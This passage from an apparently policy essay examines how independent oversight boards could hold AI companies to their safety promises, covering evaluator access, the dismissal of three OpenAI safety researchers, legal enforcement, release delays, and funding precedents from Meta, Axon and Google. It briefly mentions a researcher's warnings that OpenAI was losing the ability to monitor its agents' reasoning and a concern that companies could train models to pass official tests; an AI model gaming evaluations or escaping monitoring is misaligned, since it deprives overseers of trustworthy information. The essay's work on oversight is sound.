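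Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence left out this doubt without anyone having to lie, so a reader of the published report could not know that the company was less sure than it sounded.

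McCandlish said that METR's study began well before Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators and was separate from it. Dario Amodei made that pledge in September and, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, said that outside evaluators such as METR would be able to verify that Anthropic follows its safety commitments. Such verification is closer to an oversight board's work than anything in OpenAI's agreements, but by late November Anthropic did not appear to have announced who the evaluators would be or on what terms they would work.

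### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and said on 1 October that some of the conduct involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

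Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

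Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three fired researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

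OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that the internal investigation had uncovered a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter", that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. They did not say what the three researchers had done, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

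The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it cannot describe without making it worse. It is equally possible that the former employees lost their jobs for doing what those jobs required.

### Why staff keep quiet

A dispute like this gives employees one reason to withhold information. Homewood and colleagues list others, including worry about confidentiality agreements and a belief that speaking up will change nothing. Money also matters. In one experiment they cite, members of a group behaved dishonestly together when they shared the reward. Many employees of AI companies own shares, so a damaging finding could make a whole team poorer.

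OpenAI's policy on raising concerns bans retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, and the company says staff have been able to use an anonymous line at any hour since 2024. But reports of possible violations go to the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, which would do little to reassure an employee who fears the company.

The terms for Apollo make it harder for staff to come forward. Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore learn that an engineer with a serious complaint wanted to talk. It would also find out if the assessors asked for permission to interview her.

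A board could protect its sources better by interviewing many people and choosing most of them at random. If it spoke to 30 of the 60 people who had worked on a release, managers could not easily guess which of them had mentioned a skipped test. No company lawyer should be in the room during the interviews. Before the review starts, the company should also state in writing what its staff may discuss, so that it cannot set the limits afterwards.

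### What a company may reasonably hold back

A board's access to information need not include the right to publish everything it reads, or even to copy it, because outside reviewers can themselves cause security failures. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also mention the 2019 theft of customer data from the bank Capital One, which they attribute to an insider at Amazon Web Services who spotted the flaw during a compliance review. American prosecutors instead said that a former Amazon engineer had scanned for badly configured accounts, so the case is weaker evidence of the dangers of reviewers than the paper suggests.

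Still, a reviewer's notes about security weaknesses would be valuable to a thief, and stolen model weights could not be recovered. Other industries manage similar risks by letting reviewers read the most sensitive documents only in a guarded room, recording every file they open, and giving each reviewer only the material needed for one task. An AI company could insist on these precautions. It could also reject a particular reviewer as a security risk, but it would have to tell the board why and could not keep rejecting people until it got a team it liked.

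Trade secrets justify limits on publication, but they rarely justify keeping a document from the board. Anthropic showed METR its results from unreleased models and then removed those results from the public report. Customer data is different because the customers never agreed to the review. A board could usually work with records after the company had removed names and private content.

The law creates a harder conflict. Homewood and colleagues point out that if reviewers find that managers knew about a danger and did nothing, a court could later treat that finding as evidence of negligence. This threat is real for OpenAI, which California sued in November 2026. A company in that position has a strong reason to avoid creating records and to route difficult discussions through its lawyers.

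American law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, but the company can lose that protection by showing them to an outsider, so a board should not demand them. The protection does not cover the underlying facts. OpenAI, for instance, could withhold a lawyer's opinion on whether it had breached its framework but still have to tell the board the date it switched on a safeguard.

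Companies will sometimes claim these exceptions too broadly, and a board that accepted every claim would have no firm right to information. The charter could require a neutral reviewer with the necessary security clearance, such as a retired judge, to read each disputed document and decide within ten days whether the board may see it. The board would never see documents that the reviewer withheld, but it could tell the public that they existed and which exception applied.

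OpenAI also wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. But if assessors find that staff approved a release before anyone had read the test results, an attacker can't use that finding, and a delay would mainly benefit the company.

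### Minimum information rights

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators, whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, sets out five conditions: independence, varied expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. An oversight board would need most of what the letter calls for and some things it leaves out.

| What the charter should guarantee | What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for |
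|---|---|
| Records from all four layers that bear on a case, including those on internal models | The same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders |
| A complete, dated list of models, deployment decisions and exceptions to the policy | No such list |
| Private conversations with any current or former employee, without the company's approval | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff |
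| Answers by a deadline, written reasons for each refusal, and prompt correction of misleading answers | Openness about the access evaluators received, but no deadline or duty to correct |
| Preservation of relevant logs and messages from the day a case opens | No rule on keeping records |
| The board's own choice of reviewers, subject to a security check | Independent evaluators, but no rule on who approves individuals |
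| Enough time on site, and the right to return before publishing | No minimum period |
| Publication of findings, with redactions only on listed grounds and within a time limit | Essentially the same, with grounds such as security, privacy and intellectual property |

Most of the additions reflect the different purposes of a board and an embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour can start with whichever model seems most worrying, but a board has to establish what happened on particular dates, and a missing log or an incomplete list of releases could prevent it from doing so.

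The letter is stronger in other respects. It asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits, to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them speak to the company's directors promptly and without filtering. An oversight board should have the same access to the directors, because they may know as little as the public does about what their own staff have found.

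OpenAI's agreement with Transluce would meet only part of this standard. Transluce can publish what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, and it can reach the Safety and Security Committee without going through managers. But it has six weeks, OpenAI chooses the records, and Transluce cannot publish anything it learns about an internal model. Under those terms, a board could confirm that OpenAI had broken a promise about an internal model but could tell only the company's directors.

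## What could the board do about a breach?

When a board finds that a company has broken a promise, it can use only the powers the company gave it beforehand, unless a court or a government adds its own. The table ranks six possible powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the company must have signed | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the directors | An agreement giving the board access to information | The directors ignore the report and the public never hears of it |
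| Published finding | A promise not to block publication, except on listed grounds | The company claims that the text reveals secrets, and a court or neutral reviewer decides |
| Duty to answer | A promise to reply in public by a deadline | The board publishes the fact that the company has not replied |
| Correction of a specific decision | A promise to carry out certain kinds of ruling | The board's legal body sues for breach of contract |
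| Delay of a release | A promise to hold back a model while the board's order lasts | The board's legal body asks a court for an urgent order |
| Financial penalty | An agreed sum, or a deposit that someone else holds | The board's legal body sues for the money, or the holder pays it out |

Homewood and colleagues think that staff and managers may be more open with reviewers if the results stay private. They cite the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which keeps its reviews of power plants confidential but lets a plant disclose that a review took place. But nuclear operators also answer to government regulators who can shut them down. An AI company that ignored a private report might face no further pressure.

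The board could publish its finding so that customers, employees and legislators can react. The board should write the finding itself, because readers may suspect a company of leaving out the worst parts if it summarises its own review.

The duty to answer is a small burden for a company, but it puts the company's position on record. In the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Yoshino said that the Oversight Board's recommendations force Meta into dialogue without forcing it to act. After a breach, an AI company should have to state whether it accepts the board's finding, what it will change and by when. If it then fails to make the change, the board can point to a second broken promise, which is easier to prove than the first.

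Meta gave its Oversight Board the power to correct decisions about individual posts. An AI board could similarly order a company to run a missing test, switch a safeguard back on or publish a report it had withheld. But the Oversight Board's charter commits Meta to support the board only as far as its requests are feasible and consistent with "a reasonable allocation of Meta's resources", and that qualification would cause trouble for an AI board. Restoring a post costs almost nothing, but repeating a large evaluation takes computing power that an AI company would rather use for its next model. An AI charter should therefore make the company pay for any test it had already promised to run.

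The same charter lets Meta offer the board further remedies. An AI company could likewise start with published findings and add stronger powers once it trusted the board's work.

An enforceable financial penalty is hard to write into a contract. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, and they refuse if its purpose is to punish. A board loses very little money when a company skips a safety test, so a court might well refuse to enforce a $50 million fine. The company could instead pay a deposit to an independent trustee, who would give part of it to safety research after each serious breach. A court could still call this a penalty, but the company would have to sue to get its money back.

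For a rich company, a few weeks' delay could easily cost more than any fine it would agree to.

### Who could sue

*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the board's decisions "technically bind no one". This is true in that the board is not a court and cannot enforce its own rulings. But Meta signed legal documents, and a party to a contract can sue if the other side breaks it. Outsiders normally can't, unless the contract was clearly meant to give them rights.

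The trustees have the most obvious claim, because Meta signed the trust agreement. The text attached to the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) allows them to pursue legal claims and pay their lawyers from the trust. Their case would not be easy, because Meta says in the agreement only that it "intend[s] to follow" rulings on content, and a company's intentions can change. The agreement also treats the charter, which contains the firmer promise, as one of several "guidelines" for the trustees.

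The trustees might not want to sue either, because Meta appoints them and, under the current agreement, can direct them to resign at certain points in their terms. The agreement protects trustees from liability for their decisions unless someone proves bad faith or reckless indifference, so it would be hard to hold them responsible for doing nothing.

The company that employs the board's staff has a separate contract to provide services to Meta. If that contract repeats Meta's promise to carry out rulings, the company could sue Meta for breaking it. Board members have contracts with that company, not with Meta, so they could probably sue over their own pay or dismissal but not over a ruling Meta ignored.

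Users are in a weaker position. *Independence With a Purpose* (Thomas, Duda and Maurer, 2019) explains that the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustees mismanage it. The purpose trust behind Meta's board has no beneficiaries, because Facebook could not sensibly name all its users.

Delaware law fills part of this gap with an "enforcer", a person who can go to court to uphold the terms of such a trust. Under the Delaware Code, the trust document can name an enforcer, and if it does not, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can appoint one. Unless the trust document provides otherwise, anyone whose interest in the trust's purpose is more than "a general public interest" can ask the court to make the appointment. A user who had won a ruling that Meta then ignored might qualify, but a user who only disliked Meta's policies probably would not.

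An AI company could avoid this uncertainty by naming an enforcer from the start, such as a retired judge whom the company could not dismiss. The enforcer should also be a party to the company's promise to follow rulings. Otherwise the enforcer might be able to sue the trustees for neglecting their duties but not the company for ignoring the board.

Shareholders can sue directors who breach their duties, but only harm to the company counts. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder argued before the Delaware Court of Chancery that Meta's directors should also consider investors who own shares in many companies and lose money when Meta damages the wider economy. The court dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to the firm they run. A shareholder of an AI company would struggle to sue over a danger that fell mainly on the public.

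Shareholders would have a better case if breaking the promise were also illegal. Directors of a Delaware company can be personally liable if they knowingly ignore signs that the company is acting illegally. A published finding by the oversight board would be such a sign, and the directors would find it hard to claim they had missed it.

### What a court could order

Damages would usually achieve little, since they compensate the party that sues and the board has lost almost nothing. When money would be a poor substitute, a court can instead order a company to do what it promised, but the order must be precise. A judge could order a company to complete a named test before releasing a model, but would be much more reluctant to order it to make a risk "sufficiently minimized", the phrase in OpenAI's framework.

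Lawsuits are also slow, and millions of people could be using a model before a judge heard the case. The charter could require urgent disputes to go to an arbitrator, who would rule within days. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court will normally turn an arbitrator's award into a judgment without rehearing the case. It can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or the arbitrator exceeding the agreed powers. The arbitrator should not be a member of the oversight board, because the board would then be judging its own dispute.

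### Can directors accept an outside veto?

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are all Delaware companies, and section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company's directors in charge of its business. A company that lets outsiders block a release may therefore be giving away a decision that belongs to its directors.

The most important recent case concerns Moelis, an investment bank. Shortly before going public, Moelis agreed with its founder that it would need his approval for many major decisions. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery stressed that directors have "the ultimate responsibility for managing the business". The court recalled in a later opinion that 18 of the approval requirements had violated section 141(a).

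Delaware's legislature quickly changed the law. Since August 2024, section 122(18) has let a company make such agreements with current or prospective shareholders despite section 141(a), according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). The company can agree only to terms it could lawfully have put in its certificate of incorporation, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*.

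In January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling. It held that the founder's vetoes were at most "voidable", meaning that they stood unless someone challenged them in time. The shareholder who sued had waited nearly nine years (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the vetoes violated section 141(a).

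An AI company that wanted to give a board a veto could reduce the legal risk in several ways. It could sell the board's trust a single share, which would make the trust a shareholder and bring their agreement within section 122(18). It could also write the veto into its certificate of incorporation, since section 141(a) allows exceptions there. Anthropic uses its certificate to give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a special share that lets the trust elect directors. Changing the certificate normally takes a vote of shareholders as well as directors, so a veto written there would be harder to undo than one in a contract.

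A narrow promise might need neither step. Companies routinely sign loan agreements that forbid them to sell certain assets or borrow more, and courts do not usually treat these limits as taking over the directors' job. A promise to hold back a model until the company has run the tests in its own policy looks fairly similar. A general right to reject any release the oversight board considers unsafe looks much more like the vetoes in Moelis.

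OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors may also find a veto easier to justify than Meta's would. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider other interests besides shareholders'.

### Delaying a release

The case for letting the board delay a release is that a later ruling cannot recall published model weights or undo harm the model has already helped someone cause.

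Homewood and colleagues set out three ways a company could respond when a review finds that it has broken its policy.

The first option is to let the company proceed without delay. Keeping that freedom may make the company more willing to accept a first review, but it also leaves the company little reason to fix what the reviewers find.

The second is to delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, such as the process for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. Before the review starts, the company lists those areas and the actions it would delay, which could include public release, internal use or further training. Homewood and colleagues would let the company act only on the findings it agrees with, which is reasonable for a review it has commissioned itself. Allowing this under a board's charter would defeat the purpose of independent oversight, so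 the board or an arbitrator should settle disagreements.

The third option is to delay release until the company complies with everything. This gives the strongest incentive to comply, but a trivial lapse could block an important release. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days late, and few people would want to hold back a model for that. Even the most demanding of Homewood and colleagues' three packages uses the second option.

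Suppose that delaying a model's release costs $100 million, and that releasing it without a promised safeguard carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $200 billion. The expected loss from release is $200 million. If there is an 80% chance that the board is right about the missing safeguard, and a delay would remove the danger, then ordering the delay prevents an expected loss of $160 million, which is more than the delay costs. With these figures, the board's orders would be worthwhile on average even if it were wrong almost half the time.

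But if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only $20 million, and the delay costs more than it saves even if the board is certainly right about the breach. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well, especially in the week before a launch. The company and the board should therefore agree in advance which missing safeguards are serious enough to justify a delay.

Delay also causes problems beyond lost sales. A new model may fix security flaws in the old one, so the charter should exempt urgent repairs. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may become frustrated and that a company in a hurry to release its model may make a superficial fix, so the board would have to test the fix before lifting its order.

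Companies will object that a delay helps their rivals. This objection is strong against an open-ended pause, but weaker against an order that ends when the company does what it had already promised. A company can avoid the delay by finishing its tests on time. The objection is stronger if only one company has a board, because its rivals could skip the same tests and release first. The company with the board might then make fewer promises.

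The board could also be wrong. An order based on a missing record might hold up a model that staff had tested properly but documented badly. To limit the damage, the charter could let the board delay a model for up to 14 days when a listed safeguard appears to be missing. Any extension would need a two-thirds vote and written reasons, and the company could appeal to the arbitrator at once. The order would lapse as soon as the company showed that the safeguard worked.

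OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already stop a release, so the idea has a precedent at an AI company. But a formal power can fail when people inside the company refuse to accept it. In the same conversation with Yoshino, Klonick recalled that OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned after employees revolted. An outside board that ordered a company to delay a popular product would have even less support inside the company, so it would need to explain its reasons quickly and clearly.

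### Laws that give a company's promises force

Some laws let governments punish a company for breaking its own policy. A board can't use these powers itself, but its findings could help officials decide what to investigate.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. It must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. A first case often ends in an order rather than a fine, and the company can be fined if it breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order after the commission accused it in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A safety promise would be a harder case, since the commission would have to show that customers cared whether a company had tested if its model could help with weapons.

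California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids that difficulty. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and it bars them from making materially misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a company would struggle to use that defense if it repeated a claim after a board had shown it to be false.

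New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits starting in 2028. A board could use these audits as evidence and focus its own staff on promises the law does not cover.

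Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to private oversight. In its original form, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection in lawsuits over harm. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek outside review, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct.

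The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a serious risk that the Commission has identified, the Commission can make those commitments legally binding.

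A board is still needed despite these laws. Some of OpenAI's stronger promises, for instance, are missing from the framework it published to comply with SB 53. A public authority also chooses its cases. It may be too busy or too cautious to pursue a broken promise that has not yet hurt anyone, but a board could still publish a finding.

### A private regulator that can expel its members

A private body can do much more about a breach when a statute backs it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, is a nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. It can fine firms, suspend or ban individuals, and expel firms. The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

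If an oversight board expelled an AI company for a breach, the company could keep selling its models without anyone reviewing its promises.

FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules and hears appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the commission had a chance to review the decision. If Congress gave a private AI body similar power, the government would probably have to be able to review its harshest penalties too.

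Several people proposed such a body in 2026. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body for advanced AI, modelled on FINRA. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version of the idea and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead proposed something closer to the agency that regulates aviation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested international arrangements like those for nuclear technology.

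*How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses obstacles to the FINRA model. Elham Tabassi, who used to advise the US standards agency on AI, sees why the model appeals, since industry experts can move faster than legislators while the government still supervises them. But she points out that the Food and Drug Administration could rely on established methods for testing medicines, whereas an AI regulator would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time". She also fears that companies would train their models to pass the official tests, and that the public would assume a model that passed was safe.

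A board that checks compliance has an easier task, because it can often find out whether a company ran a test without knowing how well the test predicts disaster. But it would face Tabassi's problem whenever a promise depended on how safe a model was.

FINRA's safeguards against industry control may not be enough. Its public representatives outnumber those from industry, but Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the two groups can still share interests. She would separate the people who set safety standards from those who test the models, and keep AI companies from defining the standards they must meet. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, worries more about staff, because AI companies have hired many of the people who could audit them. He thinks it matters little who sits on an oversight body until it has secure funding, skilled staff and a binding right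 of access.

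## What makes an oversight board symbolic?

A board is symbolic if the company would have acted the same way without it. This can be true even if the board's members are independent and its reports are harsh, and a board can be symbolic on one subject and effective on another. For example, Meta had decided to leave Hun Sen's video up but removed it on the day the Oversight Board ruled, so the board changed the outcome. The board had no effect when it recommended work that Meta was already doing.

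Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its board, but for individual posts, Meta's earlier decision is a good guide. According to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), the board issued 53 decisions in 2023 and overturned Meta's original decision about 90% of the time. The rate is high partly because the board can pick cases that Meta probably got wrong. In 29 of the 53 cases, Meta had already reversed its decision after the board shortlisted the post, though it might never have reviewed the post again otherwise.

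Safety commitments are harder to judge because the company often has no earlier decision on record. If an AI company runs a missing test after its board complains, it can say it always meant to. A charter could require the company, before it sees the board's ruling, to file a short statement of what it plans to do. Anyone could later compare that plan with what the company did. A company might understate its plans to make the board look influential, but it would then have to state in writing that it intended to skip a safeguard.

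### Meta's payments since 2019

Facebook promised the trust $130 million in 2019. In 2022 the Oversight Board announced another $150 million, which Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described as a three-year commitment.

Accounts of the next round of funding differ. The Oversight Board's 2024 annual report mentions "a contribution of $30 million" to keep the board running through 2027, which sounds like a single payment. CNA, citing a blog post by the board, reported that Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years. The yearly figure is more plausible. A single $30 million payment would come to $10 million a year, a fifth of the 2022 rate, although the trust may also have had savings to draw on.

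On 28 May 2026 the board announced that Meta had added enough money to fund it through 2028. Some reports put the sum at $13 million, but this is unconfirmed. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* gave no figure, and CNA reported that the board had not disclosed one. The $13 million would fit an earlier Engadget report that the 2028 money was a smaller instalment than those before it.

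| Announced | New money | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | The board's first years |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | Probably at least $30 million a year | Through 2027 |
| May 2026 | Not disclosed | Through 2028 |

Eight weeks before the May announcement, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. According to Platformer's unnamed sources, Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. The two sides were negotiating a compromise. One option was for the trust to separate from Meta and create a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

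The May announcement removed the immediate danger but did not contradict Platformer's report, which concerned the years after 2028. It also left some doubt about the funding for 2028 itself. Engadget had reported that Meta had paid only half of that year's funding, and *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running through 2028* (Tolomia, 2026) repeated this on the day of the announcement.

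The trust protects the board only partly. Meta cannot take back what it has paid in, but if the board will run out of money within a few years and has no other contributor, Meta can still put pressure on it when deciding whether to renew the funding.

So far the pressure does not seem to have softened the board's rulings. It sharply criticised Meta's policies on AI-generated content in September 2026, while its future after 2028 was still unsettled. The cuts are more likely to affect how much work it can do. In 2024 the chair of the trust, Stephen Neal, confirmed to Business Insider that staff cuts were planned, according to WhatJobs' *Meta Oversight Board Announces Targeted Staff Cuts*. Social Media Today expected the cuts to reduce the number of cases the board heard. The board issued 65 decisions that year, 12 more than in 2023, so any loss of capacity did not immediately show in the number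 of decisions. Platformer reported that staff were expecting more layoffs in 2026.

An AI company could avoid these negotiations by endowing its board. If the trustees spent 4% of the endowment each year, they would need $750 million to provide $30 million annually, and few companies would hand over that much at the start. A rolling reserve would be cheaper. The trust would hold three years' costs, or $90 million, and the company would top it up every year. If the company stopped, the board would have three years to finish its cases and look for other support. The obligation to top up the reserve should be in a contract that the trustees can enforce, since a voluntary promise would leave the board in the same position as Meta's.

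### The cost of a decision

The Oversight Board's annual reports do not include its spending, so its cost per decision can only be estimated from Meta's funding commitments. The 2022 commitment averages $50 million a year, or about $770,000 for each of the board's 65 decisions in 2024. At the later rate of $30 million a year, each decision would cost about $460,000.

Dividing the whole budget among the 34 decisions that were not short summaries gives a cost of $0.9 million to $1.5 million per decision. These figures overstate what the board spends on a single case, because the budget also covers sorting more than half a million appeals, writing policy opinions and checking whether Meta has followed past recommendations.

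An AI board would issue fewer decisions and spend more on each, since it would have to hire technical investigators. With a $30 million annual budget and ten rulings a year, each ruling would cost $3 million, which critics would call wasteful. Funders should not judge the board by cost per decision, because a board that wanted to look efficient could lower the average by taking easy cases. A single ruling that made a company restore a missing safeguard could also be worth more than a hundred rulings about late paperwork.

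### How Meta limits the board's work

A company can also make a board less relevant by controlling what it works on. Meta cannot withdraw a case once the board has selected it, but it can withdraw a request for policy advice. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on moderating content about Russia's war in Ukraine. Axios reported that the board called the withdrawal "disappointing". The board could still rule on individual posts about the war, but it lost the chance to advise on the policy as a whole.

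Meta has also sent the board fewer cases, referring 39 in 2023 and eight in 2024, according to the board's annual reports, while the total number of cases submitted rose by about 40%. Platformer reported that referrals had slowed again by spring 2026, although Carozza said that Meta continued to refer difficult cases. The drop alone does not prove that Meta has lost interest, since it could be sending fewer but more important cases. In September, Bell questioned how much Meta still cared about the board's views, given how little it had changed its AI labels (*Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, 2026).

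The board has also had trouble expanding into new subjects. It planned to work in 2024 on "demoted content", posts that a platform shows to fewer people without telling the author. Its annual report for that year mentions no such work.

The most important limit on Meta's Oversight Board is that it needs Meta's consent to work with other companies. Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported in spring 2026 that the board had begun talks with Meta the previous autumn about working with AI companies. Meta would have to agree to change the board's legal documents, probably with the approval of its top executives, and had not said whether it would.

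Meta has approved this kind of change before, when it let the trust fund a separate organisation that settles disputes between users and platforms in Europe. But AI companies are Meta's direct competitors, and board members have received confidential briefings on Meta's moderation for years. Meta may reasonably want to know how board members would keep its secrets from a rival. Engadget also noted that Nick Clegg, who had championed the board inside Meta, left in 2025, so the board may have fewer allies there.

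The board does not need permission to do research, but a university could also have produced the useful finding that the board published in July 2026. The board tested ten AI models, including one of Meta's Llama models, and said that Meta had "no role in this research". The models were more likely to discourage users from protesting against governments that restrict speech than against governments that allow it. Their answers often cited local laws as a reason, although the researchers sent their questions from Australia, where those laws do not apply.

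If a company is its oversight board's only funder and can refuse to let the board work for competitors, it can stop the board from finding other funders. An AI company that sets up a board should agree from the start that the board may work for its competitors, subject to confidentiality rules, without keeping a right to refuse later.

### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They could advise Google but could not investigate or overrule it.

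More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, from the council because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

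Google's council closed before it could influence anything. Google had chosen all the members itself, so the dispute over their views became a dispute about Google, and closing the council was the easiest way to end it. If an independent committee had selected the members, Google could have left the dispute to that committee. A charter and a trust would also have prevented Google from closing the council so quickly.

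Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had a more serious ethics board. The board began work in 2018, published reports and could advise the company on new products before their release. In 2019 it concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose. The board may well have been the reason, although Axon might have hesitated anyway because the technology made obvious errors.

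In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The members voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools. The new plan was much larger than the one the board had rejected. Members had urged Axon to hold back, and the board publicly criticised the plan when Smith went ahead. Smith paused the project three days after announcing it, and the next day nine of the 12 members said they were resigning.

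Axon followed its board's advice on facial recognition, but ignored the board when Smith badly wanted a product. The members seem to have had more influence by objecting in public than by voting, because Smith stopped only after widespread criticism. They could use resignation to apply pressure only once, and it ended their influence over Axon's next decisions. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which the board had advised against six years earlier.

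An AI board could avoid part of this problem if the company had to wait before acting against the board's advice. Even a 30-day wait would have stopped Smith from announcing the school drones in the emotional days after Uvalde, and the members could have published their reasons without having to resign.

### Evaluators' money and ties

A board with secure money and a broad remit still needs someone to inspect the models. Only a few organisations can do this, and they are tiny compared with AI companies. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, received $13.6 million in 2024 and has funding commitments of about $71 million. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, so all of METR's commitments equal about a week of it. OpenAI has grown many times larger since.

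METR's income in 2024 was less than half of the $30 million a year that Meta reportedly promised its Oversight Board. If several AI companies created boards at once, those boards would compete for the same few evaluators. They would have to pay to train new specialists or rely on whatever time METR and similar groups could spare.

These organisations also have ties to the industry they assess. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the open letter on embedded evaluators. He describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and has made AI risk one of its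 main causes.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity funded by their investors paid the evaluators.

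Bak-Coleman also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks the answer for this network may be yes.

He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares in AI companies into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. He answers that the structure matters whatever individuals do, because the public must be able to trust it. He is right that selling shares doesn't end friendships or remove the hope of a future job.

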